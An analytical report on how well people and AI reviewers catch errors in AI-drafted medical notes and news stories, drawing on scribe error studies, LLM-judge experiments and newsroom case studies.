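The best evidence that omissions are harder to find comes from AI reviewers. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinic notes in which one note was clean and the other had a single known error. They had language models score the notes against the transcript of the visit. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models scored the faulty note lower than the clean one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the set-up. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with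 50% expected by chance.

Rewording the instructions barely helped. The models did better when they first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This breaks the vague question of whether anything is missing into small questions with definite answers. But the most sensitive version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

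Omissions were hardest to detect when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. In one of Fox's examples, the physical examination section omits a critical finding, but the doctor's conclusion refers to it. A human reader could easily miss this omission too, because the conclusion makes it look as if the finding was recorded.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found the same weakness outside medicine after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

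It is less clear that people have this weakness. Fox and colleagues note that doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and conclude that the problem may be specific to machines. That conclusion seems too strong. Biro's drafts left out medical advice, which a doctor could supply from general knowledge and the symptoms in the patient's message. A doctor can't tell from medical training that an AI scribe has left a patient's allergy out of a note.

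Doctors also leave things out when they write notes themselves. The Seoul audit found six omissions in the 50 drafts, and Song and colleagues found that 58% of the notes the six doctors had written from scratch lacked the same item. Perhaps these details did not matter much, but the finding also means that reviewers will tend to overlook whatever they would not have thought to write down.

That makes it hard to say how many omissions a draft contains. *OmitEHR (2026)* describes software trained on summaries clinicians wrote before language models were common to identify which facts in a patient's record matter. It then lists the ones missing from the AI's summary. In 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from these lists, though an omission counted if only one of the two clinicians confirmed it.

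### Where review works

The strongest evidence that human review can remove most errors predates language models. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 doctors at two American health systems. The doctors dictated, software turned the speech into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, a result O'Kane and colleagues also cite.

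| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes | Notes with at least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists' corrections reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors then removed about half of those left. These were presumably harder to find, since the easy ones had gone, but some of the doctors can hardly have read the notes. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they typed a conspicuous row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes still had these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

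The transcriptionists had the recording, and correcting the text was their whole job. The doctors had other work, and half of them waited nearly a day or longer to sign the text after it came back, when they would have forgotten details of the dictation. With an AI scribe, there is usually no transcriptionist, so the doctor is the only reviewer. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that moving all the editing to doctors could increase errors if they lacked the time to do it properly.

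These figures also show that the harm from cutting reviewers depends heavily on how good the review was, and is greatest where dedicated reviewers have access to the source. If the hospitals had dismissed the transcriptionists and the doctors had gone on removing half of the errors they received, about 240 clinically significant errors would have stayed in the signed notes instead of 21, more than eleven times as many. In Biro's experiment, where the doctors caught a third of the errors, abolishing review altogether would have raised the number of uncorrected errors by only half.

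Reviewers who know the subject also catch more errors. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* tested how well the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could find errors in X-ray and scan reports. The model caught 83% to 94% of them, performing about as well as radiologists and better than other doctors or people with no medical training. An employer that replaces a specialist with a cheaper generalist may therefore catch fewer errors, even with the same number of reviewers.

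Reviewers miss some errors even under ideal conditions. Zhou's study used two trained annotators whose only task was to look for errors, and gave them a carefully verified transcript to work from. Each still missed about 22% of the errors the other marked, though most of the missed errors were minor slips in ordinary English words.

### What nobody has tested

No one seems to have published an experiment that gives the same AI drafts to a larger and a smaller team and counts the errors each team misses. None of the experiments above varied the time per draft, either. Small's residents all had three minutes, so we don't know how much better they would have done with ten. The shape of the curve in the previous section therefore remains an assumption for human reviewers of AI text.

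There is little evidence on how often doctors catch errors even in ordinary use. Raka and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the case for AI scribes assumes doctors can find the errors and do look for them, and that published research on the scribes supports neither assumption. Most of that research measures time saved and burnout. In one study of 8,581 clinicians, those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, but residents saved 94 minutes. No study has checked whether the notes they signed were accurate. Residents, the least experienced doctors, may have saved more time because they checked the notes less, or because they had been slower at writing them.

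The closest experiment for newsrooms is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying up council meeting minutes and condensing a news article into a brief. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Some participants first had to pick a step in the AI's plan and work out what the AI had assumed, and this reduced overreliance more than the other prompts did. Participants found a different prompt more helpful, one that asked what would happen if a key step changed, so their own impressions, like those of Biro's doctors, were a poor guide to how well they had checked.

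However, the planted errors were faults in the plan, such as a missing or irrelevant step, that carried over into the draft. Spotting such a fault is quite different from noticing an invented quotation. The participants also did only five tasks and were offered a bonus for good feedback.

The closest thing to a real test of cutting human review is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, the reading workload fell by 44%, yet radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), according to Sánchez. This well-run trial shows that reducing human readings does not necessarily lead to more missed cancers.

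The MASAI result does not transfer easily to drafts. The radiologists in MASAI still looked at the mammogram itself, while the person who signs an AI-drafted note or article often sees only the model's account of the source material. The trial could also count the cancers its radiologists missed, because these tend to show up later, whereas a wrong sentence in a medical record can go unnoticed for years.

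## How AI scribes draft medical notes and what they get wrong

An AI scribe can only draft notes from the audio it records. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a checkup in Pennsylvania where the doctor, Dina Capalongo, used a scribe instead of typing notes. With the patient's permission, this kind of software records the visit on a phone, leaves out the small talk, and sorts the rest into the usual sections of a note, such as history, examination and treatment plan.

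*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scribe works at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The clinician records the visit in the phone app of the hospital's record system. When the recording stops, a transcript goes to Microsoft's servers, and within minutes the drafted sections appear in the clinician's own note template, ready to edit.

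Capalongo now has to say her findings out loud, such as that she hears no murmur in the artery under a patient's jaw. But Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon in Minnesota, told KFF Health News that narrating an uncomfortable examination to a frightened patient can be insensitive, so she records those findings after the visit. If she forgot, the draft would match the recording but omit those findings.

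AI scribes may also copy mistakes made in the conversation itself. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five visits with a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter who made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other 12. For mistakes in translating the patient's words, the rates were 80% and 100%. A clinician who speaks no Spanish has little chance of catching these errors, because the note matches what the interpreter said.

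Some mistakes that did not reach the notes are just as worrying. The clinician prescribed two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes picked up the clinician's English and wrote every six hours. Rabotin and colleagues reasonably counted this as an error the scribes had not passed on, but the record contains an instruction the patient never received.

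### How widely doctors use scribes and what they save

Far more clinicians have access to a scribe than use one regularly. Health technology experts told KFF Health News that about a third of providers have access, and Kaiser Permanente offers a scribe to more than 25,000 clinicians. Vanderbilt gave more than 2,400 people access to its scribe on one day in January 2025. By the end of March, about half of them had tried it, and it had contributed to 20.1% of that week's visit notes. *Beyond human ears* cites a large health system where over 7,000 doctors used scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months, or only about 25 visits a month each.

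Use of AI scribes can grow quickly, though. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports on a rollout in which the share of outpatient consultations using the scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in the 16 months to December 2025.

The best evidence on time savings is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues that JAMA published in April 2026. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. It measured the change in each group's working time, so that trends affecting both groups would cancel out. The scribe users' documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, or about 10%, relative to their colleagues. Their total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and their after-hours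 work did not clearly change.

Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues report that only 32% of adopters used it that often, but they counted everyone with missing usage data as an infrequent user. Among adopters with usage data, the share was 43%. The 94-minute saving among residents is based on only 37 adopters.

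The study was not randomised, and clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe. Its estimates are most reliable for the first five months. The savings look too small to explain why doctors like scribes so much. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the savings are unlikely to fully account for the fall in burnout that earlier studies found.

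### More visits or fewer scribes

If doctors filled the saved time with more patients, they would have more notes to check and no more time to check them. So far this has hardly happened. Rotenstein and colleagues found that scribe users had 0.49 more visits a week than they would otherwise have had, an increase of 1.7%, worth about $167 a month in billing. In the raw figures, visits fell in both groups, but slightly less among scribe users. None of the five health systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe.

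Vanderbilt did not require it either, but Wright and colleagues warn that making scribes available to everyone could change what the organisation later expects, even of clinicians who don't use them. It is also unclear how clinicians used the rest of the time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have spent some of it checking documentation for accuracy, which would be good for sign-off, but the study did not measure this.

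The evidence that AI replaces human scribes is clearer. Vanderbilt recovered about 40% of the cost of its system by ending contracts with remote scribes and relying less on in-person ones. *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care* lists the rising cost of human scribes among the reasons for adopting the software. Replacing scribes need not mean layoffs. Lee Schwamm, a Yale New Haven executive who co-wrote the JAMA study, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems redeploy staff in the AI era* that almost all of Yale New Haven's AI and automation has changed what staff do or let it eliminate vacancies.

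Replacing a human scribe with an AI removes a second person who heard the visit and could ask the doctor what she meant. The number of signers stays the same, because the clinician always signed the note. Some Vanderbilt clinicians reported that editing the AI drafts took up some or all of the time they saved, particularly compared with having a good scribe in the room.

### What doctors found in their own drafts

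*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports error rates from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The hospital asked each doctor to assess 20 drafts, but most did fewer, and the final sample was 356 drafts.

The doctors found omissions in 18% of these drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe included something that came up in the visit but was wrong or belonged to someone else, such as a spouse's anxiety medication. The doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

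They also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, at least one error scored 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, as the London record did. Fabrications were less common than omissions, but a larger share of them scored 4 or 5 (9 of 41, against 7 of 64).

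The ratings were subjective, and a draft that wrongly put a patient on methadone scored only 3. The doctors were volunteers and had no transcript to check against. They counted an omission when the draft lacked something they would have written. They typically assessed the draft about four hours after the visit and could not count any details they had forgotten by then, so the true rate of omissions was probably above 18%.

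According to separate data from the scribe's vendor, doctors made no edits to 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) and changed 9% of the words in the median note. If two thirds of drafts contain nothing worth correcting, a doctor who read carefully could still leave many of them unedited, so the data can't show how many notes doctors signed without reading. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, which probably has as much to do with writing style as with errors.

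Multiplying 5.3% by 14.9% gives about 0.8%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many signed notes contain a potentially serious error that nobody touched, because the two percentages come from different samples. Doctors picked the 356 drafts from their own clinics, while the 960 notes were those for which the vendor could retrieve data, and they include none from dermatology, for example. Even within one sample, the multiplication would work only if doctors were just as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as a harmless one. If they read their notes at all, they should edit the dangerous ones more often. But an edited note can still contain the serious error, as the experiment with replies to patients showed, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.8%.

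The pilot gives a rough idea of how often a signer has an important error to catch. The scribe users in the JAMA study had about 27 visits a week. At the Davis rate, a doctor who used the scribe for every visit would get one or two drafts a week with a potentially serious error and about 25 without one.

### Why the error rate depends on who is counting

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked notes against transcripts instead of doctors' memories. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Most were recorded British consultations with actors or simulated American visits. The team wrote the other 40 itself and built traps into 30 of them.

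An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, then kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Claude and a second model, GPT-5.5, tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. 618 findings survived. Because different searches often found the same error, Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. They occurred in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

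In ten telephone consultations, two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A third clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

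When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Some doctors in Zhou's study overlooked even rows of question marks marking inaudible words, and a plausible invention gives a reader much less reason to stop and check. But Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left a gap or flagged one, so it isn't clear how typical the inventions are.

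Invented names and sexes may be rarer in hospitals where the scribe has access to the patient's record, which these three scribes did not have. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

A much larger uncertainty comes from the standard of proof. The models had instructions to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. Fox and colleagues had Claude review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors, under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

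| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

For the same notes and evidence, the share of notes with an error ranges from 28% to 97%. Under the strict instruction, changing the model alone can double that share.

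There is some reason to think that clinicians would agree with the lenient end of the range, though neither end is the true rate. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 13 proposed errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever had been flagged. In a scribe vendor's research, which Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed the other errors or thought them too trivial to mention.

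The standard also affects which errors look most common. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two scribes on scripts of 11 real visits, with a researcher reading the patient's lines and medical residents reading the doctor's. Biro found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's, but only 23% of those in Fox's study. Fox's models confirmed a quarter of the proposed fabrications but 6% of the proposed omissions, partly because they did not count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere else in the note. The shares of notes with an omission were much closer, at 15.4% in Fox's study and 18% in Taylor's pilot.

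Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and benefits if buyers conclude that they can't trust an error rate without a proper evaluation. But the study did not use Composo's products, and the team published its prompts and all 618 findings so that others can repeat the process. The scribes are anonymous, so nobody can check the figures for a particular product.

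The p in the formula for escaped errors therefore has no single value. It is around 5% if only potentially serious errors count and doctors judge their own drafts, about a third under Fox's strict standard, and close to one error or more per note if anything worth fixing counts. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates without asking how each vendor counted errors could easily buy the worse scribe.

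### Whether people write better notes

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, so an error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, made this comparison using audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits. According to UW Medicine (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings.

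According to Federal Practitioner, the AI notes scored lower than the human notes on all ten measures of quality, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination. The gap was especially large in the case of a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Background noise and a speaker wearing a mask also widened the gap.

This is strong evidence that a clinician who concentrates on writing a note can beat an AI scribe. But these clinicians had no patient in front of them and none waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual. The researchers did not include professional scribes, who might have done better still. The scoring system is also questionable. Fox and colleagues report that when an earlier team had 220 emergency department notes rated twice on the original version of the scale, the two sets of scores hardly agreed,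 with a correlation of 0.07.

However, Kevin Johnson, a pediatrician and informatics executive at the University of Pennsylvania Health System, told KFF Health News that studies have generally found AI notes at least as good as traditional ones. Small's study of hospital summaries partly supports this, since senior doctors rated the AI versions more complete.

The Veterans test also compared unedited drafts with finished human notes. Taylor Anderson, who studies AI scribes in Oregon, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that would go into the patient's chart. Clinicians sign that edited note, which might be better than what the AI or a careful clinician would produce alone, but might also be worse than what a tired clinician would have written without a draft.

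Human notes contain fabrications as well. Researchers at a scribe vendor reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits. Fox and colleagues cite this result with some suspicion. The raters answered one yes-or-no question about each note, and a test that flags a fifth of doctors' notes may be too sensitive. If the raters relied on the recording, some supposed fabrications may have been true findings that the doctor never said aloud. Even so, it would be wrong to assume the human rate is zero. Some dictated notes in Zhou's study also still contained significant errors after two people had checked them.

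Doctors also reuse text from earlier notes. Fox and colleagues cite 2010 research that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive notes in hospital records. Some Vanderbilt clinicians stopped using the AI scribe or used it less because it did not let them copy earlier notes forward, as they were used to doing. A scribe that drafts each note from that day's conversation might therefore keep some outdated information out of new notes, though it also adds new kinds of error.

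### How an error spreads after signing

The formula counts each escaped error once, but the contents of a signed note can be reused in many other documents. The commentary *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) lists later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools among the places they may end up. If the note has the wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it. If the note omits the patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may never learn that it came up.

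The same software can spread an error immediately by repeating it in other documents. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, notes that scribes also generate referral letters, patient summaries and suggested billing codes, and that some suggest medication orders. If a doctor corrects the note but not the letter, the error can still reach whoever reads the letter. The Australian patient found the error about psychedelic mushrooms in such a letter.

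Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded a heart tracing (ECG) as done in the clinic that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. If the doctor signs such a note, the next doctor may assume that somebody has looked at the result, and the clinic may bill for a test that never took place. If another AI tool then summarises the record, the summary will probably mention the ECG too, and a reviewer who checks it against the signed note will find that they agree. At each step, the reviewer can do the job properly and still approve the error, because the document they check against already contains it.

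Medical coders might notice errors in an AI-drafted note. They read the finished note and turn it into codes for an insurance claim, so a coder might wonder why a telephone appointment included a physical examination. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, says that tools that suggest codes to human coders are already in widespread use. Newer tools may assign the codes themselves, which could make coders faster or replace them. If a hospital used AI both to draft notes and to assign codes, one fewer person would read each note after the doctor signs it.

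Sorin and Klang want researchers to trace errors from the visit to the draft, the signed note and everything that reuses the note, and to record whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. Such a study would need a record of the original conversation for comparison. GAO warns that some scribes may not store the recording or the transcript, which limits how well a hospital can independently check the scribes' work. Without either, someone who doubts a sentence in an old note can only ask the doctor and the patient what they remember.

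## How newsrooms check stories that a model drafted

Newsrooms are usually better placed than clinics to check a draft, because they can compare it with video of a speech, a council's published minutes or, if the reporter kept them, interview notes. But somebody has to go back to these sources, and whether that happens depends a good deal on who checks the draft. A reporter who sat through the meeting can often spot a wrong figure from memory, while an editor who wasn't there has to suspect the figure before looking it up.

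### Reporters who check summaries of their own stories

At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper does not currently let AI write them, but a model drafts a short version of each finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), the newspaper's development editor estimated that checking takes the reporter a few seconds to a couple of minutes and the editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

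The model saves a reporter an estimated one to five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day across the whole paper, but nobody has timed this. Trattner directs a research centre that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help to fund, and discloses this in the article.

The development editor guessed that reporters fix about one short version in ten, so the share with something wrong could be higher. Usually the grammar is clumsy, or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. Invented facts almost never appear, and the paper knows of no critical mistake that it has published this way. It is encouraging that reporters notice missing points, because omissions seem to be especially hard to catch for reviewers who don't know the source. These reporters do know it, having recently decided what its main point was.

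Reporters' knowledge of their own stories won't help them catch every error in a model's summary. If a reporter misheard a figure from the mayor, the story and the summary will both be wrong, and both will match what the reporter remembers.

Summaries of finished stories have caused more trouble at other newsrooms. Bloomberg News introduced them in January 2025, and by the end of March The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. Bloomberg said its subject matter experts evaluated the summaries to improve the model, which is different from approving each one before release. The Daily Beast tried AI for 150-word news summaries that it calls "cheats", and an error got through despite the safeguards, according to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

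### What checking costs someone who did not do the work

Trattner contrasts Bergens Tidende with two surveys of office workers. The software company Workday surveyed 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, and they reported that rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved them. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford asked 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. Each piece took its recipient nearly two hours to deal with.

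These are self-reports about longer documents, so they can't measure how much slower it is to check someone else's work. But Trattner's explanation is plausible. Someone who receives a colleague's AI-written report has to find out what a right answer would look like before judging whether the report contains it.

The same thing would happen at Bergens Tidende if an editor who had not read the stories checked the short versions. A 700-word story takes about three minutes to read, which is as long as some reporters need to write the short version themselves. The arrangement saves time only because the person checking has already reported and read the full story.

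A colleague at Schibsted told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common". Trattner points out that the colleague was talking about AI-generated content in general, whereas the development editor's "almost never" referred to one narrow task. Models may make fewer mistakes when they summarise a finished story, or reporters may spot the mistakes more quickly. Knowing which matters more would be useful, because only the second benefit disappears if someone other than the reporter does the checking.

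Experience at Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in Røros, suggests that the task matters a lot. The newspaper has used AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026, for jobs such as summarising documents and reworking press releases. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test"), by its editor, Vold (2026), describes invented quotations, muddled dates and sums, and conclusions that sounded more certain than the sources. Trattner is preparing a grant application with the newspaper.

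When Fjell-Ljom's staff asked the model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, it several times returned quotations, although the minutes contained none. Nobody had said the quoted words, but their content was not exactly wrong, so a reporter who knew the meeting well could easily have let them through. To catch such quotations, a reviewer has to check the exact wording against the source.

Adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem, though Vold doesn't say by how much. The newspaper runs the model on its own machine, so the model changes only when the newspaper replaces it, but it has not yet built a fixed set of tests to run after each change.

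### A model as the first reviewer

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks its work before any journalist sees it. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. A journalist then checks the suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does as well.

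The one-in-six figure measures how often the second model objected, but not how often it was right. A model that rejected suggestions at random could produce the same figure. To find the detection rate, someone would have to examine samples of both the rejected and the accepted suggestions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 of 600 suggestions are faulty. The second model rejects 100, of which 80 are faulty. Journalists then see 500 suggestions, and about one in 12 is faulty instead of one in five. The prevalence effect suggests that they would miss a larger share of the faulty ones. But even if their detection rate fell from 60% to 40%, only 24 faulty suggestions would get through, compared with 48 without the second model. A screen like this is probably worth having as long as it doesn't replace the journalist's check.

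VG has also published some AI errors that would be hard for a person to miss, so perhaps nobody read those pieces before publication. Its editor, Steiro, showed other newsroom leaders mistakes from VGX, another AI product at the paper. News Machines, a newsletter on AI in the media, lists several of them. One published summary included the system's internal reasoning, and one story mixed Norwegian and Swedish.

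Newspapers that volunteer to describe their checks may have better checks than most. Silvola (2026), in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*, spoke to a mentor who has toured Norwegian newsrooms to advise them on AI and admits to having seen some egregious cases. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that human oversight is under pressure in almost every newsroom its author spoke to.

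### Cleveland's rewrite desk

The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, goes further than Bergens Tidende and has a model draft whole news stories for its website, Cleveland.com. Its newsroom has shrunk from about 400 employees in the late 1990s to 71 (Oremus and Nover, 2026, *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*). In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired Joshua Newman to run an AI "rewrite desk". Newspapers once had rewrite desks where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose.

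A reporter now types up notes and quotations and sends them to Newman, who prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to write the article. Newman reviews the draft and sends it back to the reporter for a final check. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, sent in notes about the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers, and the desk helped turn them into a 600-word article.

This order is sensible because the last person to check the story is the one who reported it. Newman can compare the draft with the notes, but knows only what is in them. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, explained the process in *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Both Newman and the reporter verify each story, including the quotations, which the desk has found the AI is most likely to get wrong. Atassi said that errors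 do come up, but that none had been published.

The desk had been running for only about six weeks then, and Atassi could count only the errors that somebody had found. Many of its stories are short items from the suburbs, where few readers could tell that a quotation from a council meeting was slightly off.

One current or former staff member, speaking anonymously, told Oremus and Nover that the newspaper's AI stories had minimal guardrails, despite claims that people edited and fact-checked them thoroughly. Quinn disputed this and said that a reporter and an editor review every story AI drafts. The staff member may have feared for colleagues' jobs, and Quinn has a project to defend. Nobody outside the newspaper seems to have checked a sample of the stories.

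Quinn expects the reporters who cover three suburban counties to file four stories a day with AI's help. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours per story, far more than the nine minutes at Quartz, but those two hours have to include the reporting. Quinn also wants reporters to use the time they save to have coffee with mayors and police chiefs, which would leave less time for the final check of each draft.

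Some of the stories are little more than rewritten press releases, and the reporter may know nothing beyond the release. The final check can then show that the draft matches the release, but not that the release is true. The paper puts a shared byline on these stories, with the reporter's name next to "Advance Local Express Desk". Stories that took more reporting carry only the reporter's name, even if AI wrote the text. Quinn told CJR that AI is a tool like Microsoft Excel, and that the paper never disclosed using Excel either.

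In September 2026, a story ran under reporter Kaitlin Durbin's name while she was on her honeymoon. According to Tobitt, she wrote on X that the story did not even draw on her past reporting.

This doesn't disprove Atassi's claim, made seven months earlier. Nobody has reported a false statement in the story itself or established that the rewrite desk drafted it. But if the reporter named on a story always gave it a final check, this story would not have run in Durbin's absence. Either another reporter checked it and the wrong name went on it, or no reporter checked it.

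### An audit of published newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026) covers about 186,000 articles that some 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that splits a text into segments and estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each one, labelled about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. In a sample of 100 articles with that label, only five disclosed any use of AI. In another version of the paper, Russell and colleagues (2025) counted seven disclosures by authors in a sample of 200.

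Two members of the team, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, developed Pangram, so its reliability matters more than usual. The paper reports several checks.

| Check on Pangram | Result |
|---|---|
| The company's own test on news articles | 0.001% of human-written articles wrongly flagged |
| A separate academic study | 0.08% wrongly flagged |
| Opinion pieces published before ChatGPT existed | 5 of 5,029 flagged (0.1%) |
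| A rival detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles Pangram called human | Agreed on 490 |
| GPTZero on 500 articles Pangram called AI-generated | Agreed on 392 |

The old opinion pieces are the most convincing check, because ChatGPT cannot have written them. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of all the newspaper articles, fewer than 200 of its 17,059 flags would be wrong. The opinion pieces came from three national papers, though, and Pangram might make more mistakes on formulaic local news. GPTZero gave a different label to more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think this is mainly because the two programs treat mixed texts differently. The 9% estimate is probably about right, but it would be unwise to accuse a reporter based on one label.

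More important for sign-off, the team manually reviewed 200 articles and found at least one false claim in 41 of the 100 labelled AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 labelled human-written. Articles in the AI group were therefore 8.2 times as likely to contain one. Because only five articles in the human group had a false claim, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to about 20, though even 3 would be a large difference.

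Newsrooms miss some errors before publication. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News article about a Board of Commissioners meeting do not appear in the meeting's transcript. The Advocate-Messenger published a history of itself that said it prints five days a week, when it prints twice a week. Anyone who worked there could have caught that, so either nobody on the staff read the article properly or they read it without thinking about what it said.

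Russell and colleagues call all of these errors hallucinations, but they counted factual inaccuracies of any kind. Another was a wrong expiry date for a federal programme, a mistake that people make too. The team also does not mention hiding Pangram's labels from whoever checked the articles. A checker who knew that an article had been flagged might have looked harder for errors.

The two groups of articles also differed in their mix of newspapers and subjects. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. A small paper with no copy editor might use more AI and also publish more mistakes in the stories its staff write themselves. Part of the gap between 41% and 5% could therefore come from weaker checking rather than AI. One outlet in the collection, the Argonaut, had only AI-generated articles, published under invented reporters'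 names.

The 41% also applies only to stories published more or less as the model wrote them. If a reporter rewrote half of a draft, Pangram would probably label the article as mixed, and the review left out mixed articles. So the figure is a poor guide to a desk like Cleveland's, if the reviews there happen as Atassi describes. The models of summer 2025 were also weaker than today's, so the same review might find fewer errors now.

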